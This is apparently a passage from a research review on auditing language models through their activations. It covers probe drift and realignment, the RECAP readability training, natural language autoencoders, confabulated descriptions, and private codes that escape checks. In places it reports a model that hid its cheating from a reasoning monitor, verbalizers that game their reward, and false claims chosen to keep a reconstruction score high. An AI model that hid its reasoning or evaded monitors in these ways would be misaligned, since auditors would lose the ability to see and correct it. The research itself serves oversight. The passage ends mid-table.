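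Most of the evidence for this risk comes from related methods. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning led the model to hide its cheating instead of becoming honest. In another study from that year, fine-tuning with a probe in the loop made a property harder to detect, but newly trained probes could detect it again, so the information had survived in a form the old probe couldn't read.

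Dingeto's own experiment produced a more serious loss. He trained toy target models to bring their activations closer to their reconstructions, and at every strength he tested, this removed content that probes had previously been able to read. Newly trained probes also failed to read it, so the information had not just moved. A reconstruction leaves out part of the activation, and pulling the activation towards it removes the same part from the model. The models predicted text as well as before, so an ordinary performance test would have missed the damage. The result may not carry over to large models, but it is a good reason not to use reconstruction quality as a training target for the model being examined.

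### Probes that go out of date

Further training can defeat a probe even when nobody is training against it. In Dingeto's small models, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. The information was still there, but the model now encoded it differently. To realign a probe, a researcher runs the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and fits a map between their activations:

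h_old ≈ A · h_new + b

Here A is a matrix and b is a vector. The researcher passes each new activation through the map and gives the result to the old probe. Fitting the map took about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, six of which involved moving a probe between separately trained models. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or mixed some directions.

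*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested safety probes on two larger open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. It measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but in only 1–3% of cases after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. Realignment repaired all 111 stale cases in the repair test.

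Dingeto describes this as the same drift, but it was much milder. The median loss in AUC after fine-tuning was about 0.04 to 0.06, and 14% of the probes fell below 0.70. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones were fairly stable, even after safety fine-tuning.

A verbalizer can go out of date in the same way, since it is also trained on one version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions, although they did not study this carefully. If descriptions change after a training run, an auditor should check whether the model has changed or the verbalizer no longer describes it accurately. Realigning the activations or retraining the verbalizer would help distinguish the two.

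### Training a model to be readable

Dingeto's solution is to change the target model on purpose. His method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), starts with a choice of content that should stay readable. During training, small linear classifiers called heads try to predict this content from the activations at one layer. Their errors count towards the target's own training loss:

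total loss = L_text + w · L_heads

L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, L_heads is the penalty for the heads' errors, and w sets the balance between them. The target can lower L_heads only by arranging its activations so that the heads can read the chosen content. RECAP takes its correct answers from outside the model, unlike the failed reconstruction method.

Dingeto first tested RECAP on small models trained on template stories. Each story had slots for details such as a name, a place and an object, so the correct description of every activation was known. He measured readability with newly trained probes, in case the model had learned to encode the chosen content in a way that only the original heads could read. The new probes recovered that content perfectly in all five runs. The heads recovered nothing about details that came later in the story, as expected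 if they were reading the activation. New NLAs trained on these models also stated the chosen content correctly almost every time. On ordinary models, NLAs had stated a fully readable detail correctly only 44–96% of the time, depending on the run.

The text-prediction loss rose by 0.001 nats, which means that the model gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

The second test continued training Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The heads had to predict which words from a list had appeared in the preceding 64 tokens.

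| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP, 64 words |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of new probes | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words stated by a new verbalizer that were correct | 0–6% | 44–46% |
| Added text-prediction loss | – | 0.010 nats |

The penalty was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 64 words, but rose to between 0.14 and 0.20 nats for 512 words. An early version of the heads for 512 words achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent", without making any words readable. Only the independent probes revealed this, and Dingeto fixed it by giving more weight to the words that were present.

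The verbalizer benefited only partly, since more than half the words it stated were still wrong. A probe that found the same share of the words was right about 80% of the time. A larger model and a direct reward for true statements did not close the gap. Dingeto therefore recommends using probes to check the verbalizer's claims. On the RECAP model, a probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the ordinary model.

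When Dingeto continued training without the heads, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps. He trained new probes at each stage, so the loss was not due to old probes becoming misaligned. Using the heads on every tenth step preserved much of the gain.

### What a readable model reveals about an ordinary one

A model trained in this way is a poor guide to the model that ordinary training would have produced. In one of the Pythia tests, a new probe that had to identify the word eight tokens back from a list of 64 was right 99% of the time on the RECAP model and 12% of the time on the ordinary one. A researcher who studied only the RECAP model would wrongly conclude that Pythia normally keeps this information in an easily readable form. The problem remains even though the training only slightly worsens text prediction, because two models can predict text equally well while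 storing information differently. Similarly, Tower of Hanoi players who had to give reasons for their moves are a poor guide to players who didn't.

If a developer deploys the RECAP model, the auditor no longer needs to know about the ordinary model. But the improvement covers only the content chosen in advance. For words outside the list, probes checked claims no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. In the story models, making some details readable made others harder to read, although this did not happen in Pythia.

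Content can also be readable without affecting what the model does. Dingeto found that replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so RECAP supports content claims better than process claims. The heads need correct answers to learn from, which are easy to get for words in a text but not for an unspoken intention to deceive. Dingeto made only facts about the text readable, and an auditor could have checked those by reading the text.

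## What accurate reconstruction shows about a description's truth

Every description from a natural language autoencoder has a reconstruction score, which measures how well the original activation can be rebuilt from the description and requires no labels or probe. The score would be most valuable for checking claims about hidden intentions, where auditors have no correct answers to compare with. But it can help them only if descriptions that reconstruct an activation well are also likely to be true.

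### The case for trusting the score

The reconstructor receives only the description, so it can't recover an activation from unrelated text. Dingeto measured how well it recovers activations from descriptions, using the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. His score compares the direction of the reconstruction with that of the original activation, where 0 is the average score against a wrong activation and 1 is a perfect match. The descriptions averaged 0.84, compared with 0.27 when he gave the reconstructor the text the target model had read instead. Part of the gap exists because the reconstructor was trained on descriptions and not on ordinary text, but Dingeto concludes that the descriptions contain much more than a restatement of the input.

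Descriptions also become more specific as reconstruction improves. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and tested them on pairs of similar texts. They illustrate such a pair with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model that saw only a description had to answer a question whose answer differs between the two texts, such as who lent the book. Guessing gives the right answer a probability of 0.5. The typical probability was between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on the model, with descriptions from just after the warm start, and between 0.68 and 0.82 with descriptions from later in training.

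A good reconstruction is evidence that the description as a whole depends on the activation. The dispute is about whether it also supports the description's individual claims.

### Identifying a state without describing it truly

Šekrst and Geld argue that it does not support claims about what a state does. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a description for enabling the reconstructor to recover the activation.
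2. To enable this, the description has to identify the activation, meaning that it distinguishes this activation from others.
3. A description can identify a state without stating truly what the state does.
4. A high score therefore cannot certify a process claim.

The first premise describes how the method works, and the second follows because the reconstructor has no other input. The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Šekrst and Geld compare the situation to a police line-up. A witness may know nothing about what a suspect did that night and still describe him well enough for the police to pick him out.

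Their main example is a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Suppose the reconstructor needs only the hedging words. Deleting the claim about the decision would then leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. An experiment that altered the activation could distinguish these versions, because only the claim about softening bad news predicts that the model would deliver the news differently.

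Šekrst and Geld present this as a limiting case, and real descriptions probably fit it less neatly. A model that is about to soften bad news is likely to have a different activation from one that is apologizing for a typing error, so words about the decision would help to identify the activation and would earn some reward. The argument still holds, because the reward depends on how close the reconstruction is, and a false account of the decision that brought it equally close would earn the same reward.

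They treat the rabbit couplet the same way. They grant that changing "rabbit" to "mouse" moved the reconstruction, but reply that "rabbit" only identifies a region of activation space, and that the steering experiment was needed to show what the state in that region does. They are right about the process claim. The score supports the content claim somewhat more, because if "rabbit" gives a better reconstruction than "mouse", the activation is closer to what the reconstructor produces for "rabbit". But that inference assumes that the word has its ordinary meaning for the reconstructor.

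### Why the score cannot fix what words mean

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee this assumption. Suppose a verbalizer correctly writes "trademark" for texts about trademarks and "copyright" for texts about copyright. If the two words are swapped in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading, every reconstruction is exactly as good as before. But an auditor who reads the descriptions will be wrong about the topic of every one of these texts.

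The general proof takes one line. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any consistent relabelling of texts that can be undone. The relabelled pair writes σ(V(h)) and reads each text through σ⁻¹, so its reconstruction is

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

which is the original reconstruction. Any score that depends only on the reconstruction must therefore be the same for both pairs. This goes further than Šekrst and Geld's argument, because it covers claims about the input and the content as well as claims about processes.

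However, this result only shows what is possible. Real NLAs start by imitating ordinary English, and the KL penalty discourages them from moving away from it. Denamganaï accepts that better reconstruction could still correlate with truer descriptions among trained NLAs, which experiments would have to test.

### True claims help more on average

The best evidence for the score comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted claims about the input text from descriptions, one at a time, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Among the false claims, deleting one related to the text's subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. If true claims increase the reward more than false ones, training should favour them, and a claim whose deletion greatly worsens the reconstruction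 should be more likely to be true.

Šekrst and Geld answer that closeness to the right region explains both findings. True claims about a text are usually the closest, related false claims come next, and unrelated ones are far away. They add that a measure of truth would penalize all false claims equally, which is too strong, since a sensible measure of accuracy could give partial credit for a near miss. But partial credit is a problem for an auditor who needs to know whether the text mentions a particular king or is only about the right dynasty.

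The evidence also has limits that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The differences were noisy, so they called the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims. They expected the advantage of true claims to reduce confabulation during training, but the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat. Every claim they deleted was about the input text, so the result doesn't directly support claims about what the model was doing.

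### Training on false descriptions

A more demanding test is to start an NLA with false descriptions and see whether the reward corrects them. Denamganaï cites a 2026 experiment that did this with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers used Anthropic's published code and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

The researchers first tested irrelevant material by adding a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every one of Claude's descriptions. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated the sentence. Reward-based training removed it completely within 100 steps, or about 12% of the run. In a harder version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did.

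These results are encouraging, but training removes text that doesn't help reconstruction, whether or not that text is true. A sentence that appears in every description can't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another, and it uses up part of the 150-token limit. The verbalizer gets a higher reward by using that space for words that vary with the activation. The praise of Carthage woven into the descriptions did vary a little, but it took more words to convey the same information.

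The researchers then asked Claude for false statements related to each text. For an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in fourteenth-century Portugal. The researchers trained one NLA on statements like these and another on ordinary descriptions. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each claim was true of its text.

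| Measure | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor read Claude's own text, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs finished with almost the same reconstruction quality, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. The reward slightly improved the NLA that started with false statements but made the ordinary one worse, and neither was right about most things.

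The researchers suggest two explanations for why false descriptions can reconstruct activations so well. One is that a few true fragments account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude had to write falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, for example in a false claim about the grain that should follow "wheat". A judge marks such a claim as false, but the reconstructor still gets the word from it. An informal test in *some observations about nla explanations* suggested that a description's final paragraph, which deals with the last token, matters more to reconstruction than the others. When the researchers trained an NLA using only that paragraph of Claude's descriptions, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

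The other explanation is that the false statements follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood for texts about crafts and another for texts about libraries, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

In a quick follow-up, one of the researchers trained a verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. It never learned to quote accurately and instead invented passages, usually on roughly the right subject and ending with the right word. These passages also reached an FVE of 0.67. Very different kinds of text can evidently earn about the same reward.

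All of these runs used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The low percentages do not apply to the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, whose claims are true much more often. But its FVE is lower, at 0.61, so FVE would be a poor way to choose between the two.

### Changing one claim at a time

A high score for a whole description might still rest on only a few of its claims. To find out which ones, Dingeto took descriptions from the released Qwen NLA and had a language model change a single specific claim in each, for example by replacing a name with another name. He then measured

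drop = score of the original description − score with one claim changed

If the drop exceeds a small threshold, the reconstruction depends on that claim. Dingeto calls this property grounding, but "reconstruction dependence" is a clearer name because the measure shows whether the reconstructor uses a claim, not whether the claim came from the activation. A verbalizer could correctly read a name from the activation and include it in the description, and the reconstructor could still ignore it.

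Of the 1,517 specific claims he tested, reconstruction depended on 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The quality of the edits strongly affects these figures. The editor he used for the audit made clean changes 99% of the time. Another language model he tried as an editor did so only 68% of the time and often rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the apparent dependence about sevenfold.

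The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control test, Dingeto used topics he knew the activations encoded, and the score recovered them only 28% of the time. A small change to a long description may also have little effect on the score if the rest of the text still implies the original claim. The true share could be several times higher, but even then most specific claims would make little difference to the score.

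One reason is that the activation often doesn't contain the details. Probes reading a single activation were about one-third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. The verbalizer writes specific names and numbers anyway, and the reconstructor makes little use of them. Rewriting the descriptions in various ways confirmed that the reconstruction score depends mainly on their general meaning.

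| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask the content words | 4% |

Dingeto also tried to fix the problem by rewarding the verbalizer for claims that reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but the audit found no more such claims than before. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

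The score also gives little protection against someone who wants to deceive an auditor. In a test on Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced a true word in a description with a word that did not appear in the text. A randomly chosen false word lowered the score by 0.173, while one chosen to keep the score as high as possible lowered it by only 0.022, about 87% less.

### Private codes

A claim may be false even if reconstruction depends on it. Dingeto found this in the small story models that he also used to test RECAP. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later she juggled and found a bead. The NLA's description scored 0.94 on reconstruction, but it had her at a market with a mirror, and later painting and finding a shell.

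| Claim in the description | True? | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. The claim about painting could not have come from the activation, because Mia's activity appears later in the story and the template sets it at random. Training had given the word "paint" a use between the verbalizer and reconstructor that had nothing to do with painting. Dingeto calls this a private code, and it appeared in all five of his runs with ordinary training, which did not reward the models for hiding anything.

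To check that the code was private, he gave the descriptions to an independent reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. In the parts of the story that carried codes, reconstruction depended on 53–89% of the claims with the original reconstructor, but only 8–23% with the independent one. The independent reconstructor still depended on true claims, so the drop was not simply due to worse reconstruction. The codes disappeared when he trained the target models with RECAP.

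Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarizing the descriptions or removing their contradictions lowered FVE substantially, but those changes also remove information. They conclude there is little evidence of hidden codes.

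This is good evidence against codes that rely on exact wording, such as the choice between two synonyms or the order of the points, but much weaker evidence against codes like the one in Mia's story. If "market" stands for the forest, a paraphrase will change it to "bazaar" and a French translation to "marché". Both keep the false meaning, so a reconstructor that responds to meaning can still use it. The high score that survived paraphrasing in Dingeto's own audit has the same limitation. Only a reconstructor that does not share the convention can expose this kind of code.

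### Testing what a reader can learn

Denamganaï tried such a swap on two NLAs that Anthropic released, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts, then produced up to eight false versions of each by altering one or two claims. For example, one false version changed a story about reality-shifting into one about time travel. The reconstructor converted the NLA's description and each account into activations, and the test selected the account whose activation was closest to the description's.

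Denamganaï scored each method by how much the right description helped, compared with a description from another conversation:

gain = (accuracy − accuracy with the wrong description) / (1 − accuracy with the wrong description)

Accuracy here is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one. If a method's accuracy is 56% with the wrong description and 61.5% with the right one, its gain is 0.055/0.44, or about 12% of the possible improvement.

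On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own, so there was no sign of a private code. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's, which suggests Gemma's describer and reconstructor had developed some private conventions. Such conventions can't be the main problem, because both NLAs did poorly at picking out the true account even with their own reconstructors. The gains were about 18% for Qwen and at most 28% for Gemma, and they were no longer significant when Denamganaï reworded the true account.

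A language model reading the descriptions as ordinary English did little better, gaining 12% with Qwen's descriptions and about 25% with Gemma's. The same model gained 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. But when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, methods that used Qwen's descriptions or activations gained 58–74%. The descriptions were good enough to identify the conversation but not to distinguish a true account of it from a similar false one, which is close to what we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

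Some of the failures may be harmless. Each description came from one activation near the end of the conversation, which may not have held the altered detail, and omitting a detail does not make a description false. The omission is harder to excuse in a test by Denamganaï, who put a hint in the prompt of a multiple-choice question and asked whether the hint had caused the model's answer. A simple probe could find this in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little about its effect from them. An NLA can evidently reconstruct activations well while leaving out the fact about the model's processing that an auditor most needs.

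### Useful information that earns no reward

The score can also fail to reward a true and informative description. Lek and colleagues show why with a short calculation. NLAs scale both the activation h and the reconstruction u to length 1, so the squared error is

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(h · u)

where h · u is the dot product, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Usually several activations are compatible with a given description. If m is their mean, the average error is 2 − 2(m · u). The best the reconstructor can do is to point u in the direction of m, which gives

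lowest average error = 2 − 2‖m‖

The reward therefore depends on the compatible activations only through their mean.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). Without a description, the mean is (0, 0) and the lowest average error is 2. If the verbalizer truthfully writes "horizontal", this rules out half the possibilities, but the mean of right and left is still (0, 0), so the lowest average error is still 2. For example, if the reconstructor always outputs (1, 0), its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half.

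The description "right or up" also rules out half the possibilities. But the mean of those two activations is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71, so the lowest error falls to 0.59. So two equally informative and true descriptions get very different rewards. In practice, the means will rarely be exactly equal, so the blind spot will usually be partial.

Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, which they call Flow-NLA. The reconstructor no longer has to produce the activation from the description alone. It also receives a noisy copy of the activation,

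noisy copy = a · h + b · ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of the activation is still visible. Its task is to work out what the noise was, using the description as a clue. This is how diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise.

In the four-direction example, let the true activation be right, (1, 0), and suppose that the noisy copy, divided by a, is (0.55, 0.5). With b/a = 0.6, the copy alone gives right a probability of 51% and up 44%. The best estimate lies between the two, at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal", which had no value before, now rules out up. The probability of right rises to about 96%, the estimate moves to (0.91, 0), and the squared error falls to less than 0.01.

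How much a description helps depends on the amount of noise. With almost none, the reconstructor can see the activation and doesn't need the description. With nothing but noise, the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again and has the same blind spot. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

reward = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ, for λ from −8 to 8

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) measures how strong the activation is relative to the noise. Lek and colleagues show that this reward, minus a term that is the same for every description of a given activation, is a lower bound on log P(activation | description). Raising the reward therefore favours descriptions that make the actual activation more probable, whatever the mean. In the example, the average reward for "horizontal" is about 0.69 higher than for an uninformative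 description. This difference is log 2, the information gained by ruling out half the possibilities.

The only other change to the verbalizer's training is that a running average of recent versions of the reconstructor calculates the reward. This keeps the reward from fluctuating sharply as the verbalizer and reconstructor adapt to each other.

In tests on three open models, Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as those of ordinary NLAs and contained fewer unsupported claims. The calculation doesn't explain this reduction, because it shows only that the new training objective can reward more kinds of information, which need not be true. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the training runs may have contributed to the reduction. Denamganaï's relabelling argument also applies to Flow-NLA, because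 if words were swapped consistently, a reconstructor that undid the swap would remove the noise exactly as well as before.

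## How often descriptions are false and which signs predict it

Reconstruction scores can't show whether an individual claim is true, so researchers check the claims directly. They usually give a language model the description and the text that the target model read. This judge model splits the description into separate claims and checks whether the text supports each one.

The method tests only claims about the input. Lek and colleagues told their judge to ignore predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their conclusions about confabulation to input claims.

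A claim that is false of the text may still be true of the activation. For example, the claim that an English message opened with Russian was false, but the sparse autoencoder feature for Russia suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 did represent the idea.

Cases like this probably don't explain most false claims, because a model that misread most of the names in ordinary web text would be bad at predicting that text. Dingeto also checked whether the correct facts could be found in the activations. For 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token, he applied the target model's output layer directly to the activation. The correct value was among the 50 highest-ranked tokens for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA read, and for 10.1% near the end of the model. This method mainly detects tokens the model is close to outputting, so it could have missed some facts. Still, the result suggests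 that the verbalizer was mostly inventing these details rather than reporting the target's mistakes.

### The measured rates

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims and sorted them by how specific they were.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share the text supports |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | About 64% |
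| Entity | The text mentions a figure named Jungjong | About 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | About 24% |

Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category, so the percentages are approximate. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

Lek and colleagues found higher error rates in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. To test how much a reader could learn from the same descriptions, they showed a language model only the description and asked it to answer classification questions about the text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense, and to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

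| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Classification accuracy | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with those for Opus, because the texts and judges were different and Lek and colleagues did not separate themes from details.

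### Why mostly false descriptions can be useful

One of the texts explained that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader can still tell from the description that the text is revealing someone's real name. Two of the invented surnames end in "-ell", as Grizzell does.

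A reader may need only one correct claim in a description to answer a classification question, even if the rest are false. If a description states the topic correctly and then invents nine details, 90% of its claims are false, but a reader can still answer every question about the topic.

Lek and colleagues used their pairs of similar texts, 658 in all, to measure how much descriptions convey beyond the topic. A judge answered each pair's question about one text, first using that text's own (matched) description and then using the (mismatched) description of the other text. The score is

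separation = log P(correct answer | matched description) − log P(correct answer | mismatched description)

If both descriptions mention only the shared topic, both probabilities are 0.5 and the separation is zero. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.75 with the matched description and 0.25 with the mismatched one, the separation is log 3, or about 1.1.

After the warm start, the average separation was between 0.6 and 1.1, depending on the model. Within a few hundred training steps, it rose to between 1.2 and 2.4. The correct answer was then typically 3 to 11 times as probable with the matched description, up from 2 to 3 times.

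Most of the increase came from mismatched descriptions making the judge more confident in the wrong answer. That answer is correct for the text the mismatched description came from, so this isn't a defect. The logarithm also exaggerates this part of the score. A matched description can raise the probability from 0.5 to at most 1, a gain of 0.69, but the score can fall without limit.

Readers did much worse in Denamganaï's test, probably because his false accounts changed only one or two claims, while Lek and colleagues could ask about any difference between two separate texts. Auditors usually have a harder task than either group of readers because nobody gives them a list of possible answers.

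### How training changes the rates

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs, but it rose by up to 11 percentage points after the warm start in the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained. Lek and colleagues combined this rate with the number of writing defects into an index, which correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 to 0.96. The index and reconstruction quality both rose over the same training run, so the correlation doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

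Flow-NLA, which rewards descriptions for helping to remove noise from an activation, largely prevented the increase.

| Target model | False claims, ordinary NLA | False claims, Flow-NLA | Classification, ordinary NLA | Classification, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

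This is an improvement with little loss of classification accuracy, but most claims are still false. On two of the three models, Flow-NLA's descriptions were also slightly worse for predicting whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

Bazzani and Mossing ended training with 50 steps that rewarded true claims, which made the verbalizer's claims about the text substantially more accurate. The judge compared each description with the preceding text and with four continuations that the target model might write. It ignored claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, so the reward did not train the verbalizer to make those claims more accurate.

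Descriptions can also become more accurate by becoming less specific. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. A version rewarded for accuracy throughout training described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is correct but less informative. The shorter phase of supervision mostly avoided this loss of detail.

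Generating several descriptions and keeping the best doesn't help much either. When Dingeto had a judge choose the most truthful of five descriptions, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%, because too few of the candidates were accurate.

### Specific claims and repeated claims

Specificity is the easiest warning sign to use. In the Opus results, a claim about the theme was more than twice as likely to be true as a claim about a detail. This is partly because broad claims are easier to get right. "The text concerns Korean history" is true of many more texts than "the text mentions Jungjong". An auditor can often replace a detail with the theme behind it, but this may remove what made the claim worth investigating. For example, replacing "the model is planning to hide a broken rule" with "the model is thinking about rules" makes the claim safer but much less useful.

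Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also place more trust in claims that recur at nearby tokens. They described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final description appeared in the earlier descriptions. True claims recurred more often than false ones.

Bayes' rule shows how much this should change an auditor's confidence:

odds after = odds before × P(recurs | true) / P(recurs | false)

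If a claim about a detail has a 24% chance of being true, about 24 of every 100 such claims are true and 76 are false. Assuming for illustration that 60% of true details and 20% of false ones recur, a likelihood ratio of 3, about 14 true claims and 15 false ones would recur. A detail that recurs would then have about a 49% chance of being true, and one that doesn't would have about a 14% chance.

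Under these assumptions, recurrence doubles the chance that the detail is true but still leaves it slightly more likely to be false. Reaching 90% would require a likelihood ratio of about 28. A theme with a 64% starting chance of being true would reach 84% with the same ratio of 3, so the starting rate matters as much as recurrence.

The auditor can't multiply by 3 again for each further repetition. Neighbouring activations share much of their information, and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so its errors can recur too. For example, the verbalizer that learned to include a call for the destruction of Carthage at first included it in every description.

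Recurrence is also a poor test for brief states. In the rigged calculator case, the references to deception appeared only around the misreported answer, and that position was the most informative thing about them. An auditor who required a claim to persist over ten tokens might have discarded them.

### Deleting claims and comparing with sparse autoencoders

Deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets is a weak test of whether the claim is true, but it takes little compute. Dingeto found that replacing a claim's words with neutral filler identified nearly the same claims as having a language model rewrite them.

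Reconstruction can depend on false claims. In Dingeto's NLA for the ordinary Pythia-160M, reconstruction depended on 48% of the stated words, but only 6% of all stated words were correct. At least seven in eight of the words it depended on were therefore wrong, even if they included every correct word. Larger NLAs may do better, but a large drop in reconstruction doesn't prove that a claim is true.

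A small drop in reconstruction quality doesn't prove that a claim is false either. In the released Qwen NLA, reconstruction detectably depended on so few specific claims that many true ones would probably also fail the test.

Agreement with a sparse autoencoder, which has little capacity to guess, is better evidence that the activation contains the claimed content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and autoencoder features, even though many of the specific claims were false. Features tend to capture broad concepts, while the descriptions are often more specific. If a description about Korean history names the wrong chronicle, a feature for Korean history would support the theme but wouldn't reveal the error. Sparse autoencoders also don't cover every concept, so a missing feature is weak evidence against a claim.

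### How questions affect an oracle's answers

The wording of the question also matters with activation oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles from their NLAs and found that simple rewording raised or lowered test scores by about 10 points. In a test about why a model had responded as it did to a risky request, one version of the question was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" Another version included a plausible reason, that the assistant had answered "out of ethical concern".

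An oracle can invent an explanation even when asked an open question. In the same test, a user had asked about bypassing electronic locks, and one oracle explained the response by claiming that users choose the brand name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that they trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

Bauer and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities an oracle assigns to "Yes" and "No" instead of relying on the word it writes, because the probabilities are less sensitive to wording. They also found that giving the oracle activations from more positions reduced hallucinations roughly in proportion to the number of positions. But more positions also make text inversion easier, so a more accurate answer may be less informative about the model's internal state.

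### Whether an oracle knows when it is right

An oracle's guesses would be less of a problem if its confidence could be used to identify them. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five measures of confidence on four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each oracle had to name the secret word of a model trained to play Taboo. There were 20 possible words and 6,000 trials for each combination of measure and oracle.

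Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If an oracle is right on 60% of the answers it gives 80% confidence, the error for those answers is 0.20. AUC here is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. The ranges below cover the four oracles.

| Measure of confidence | Accuracy of the answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
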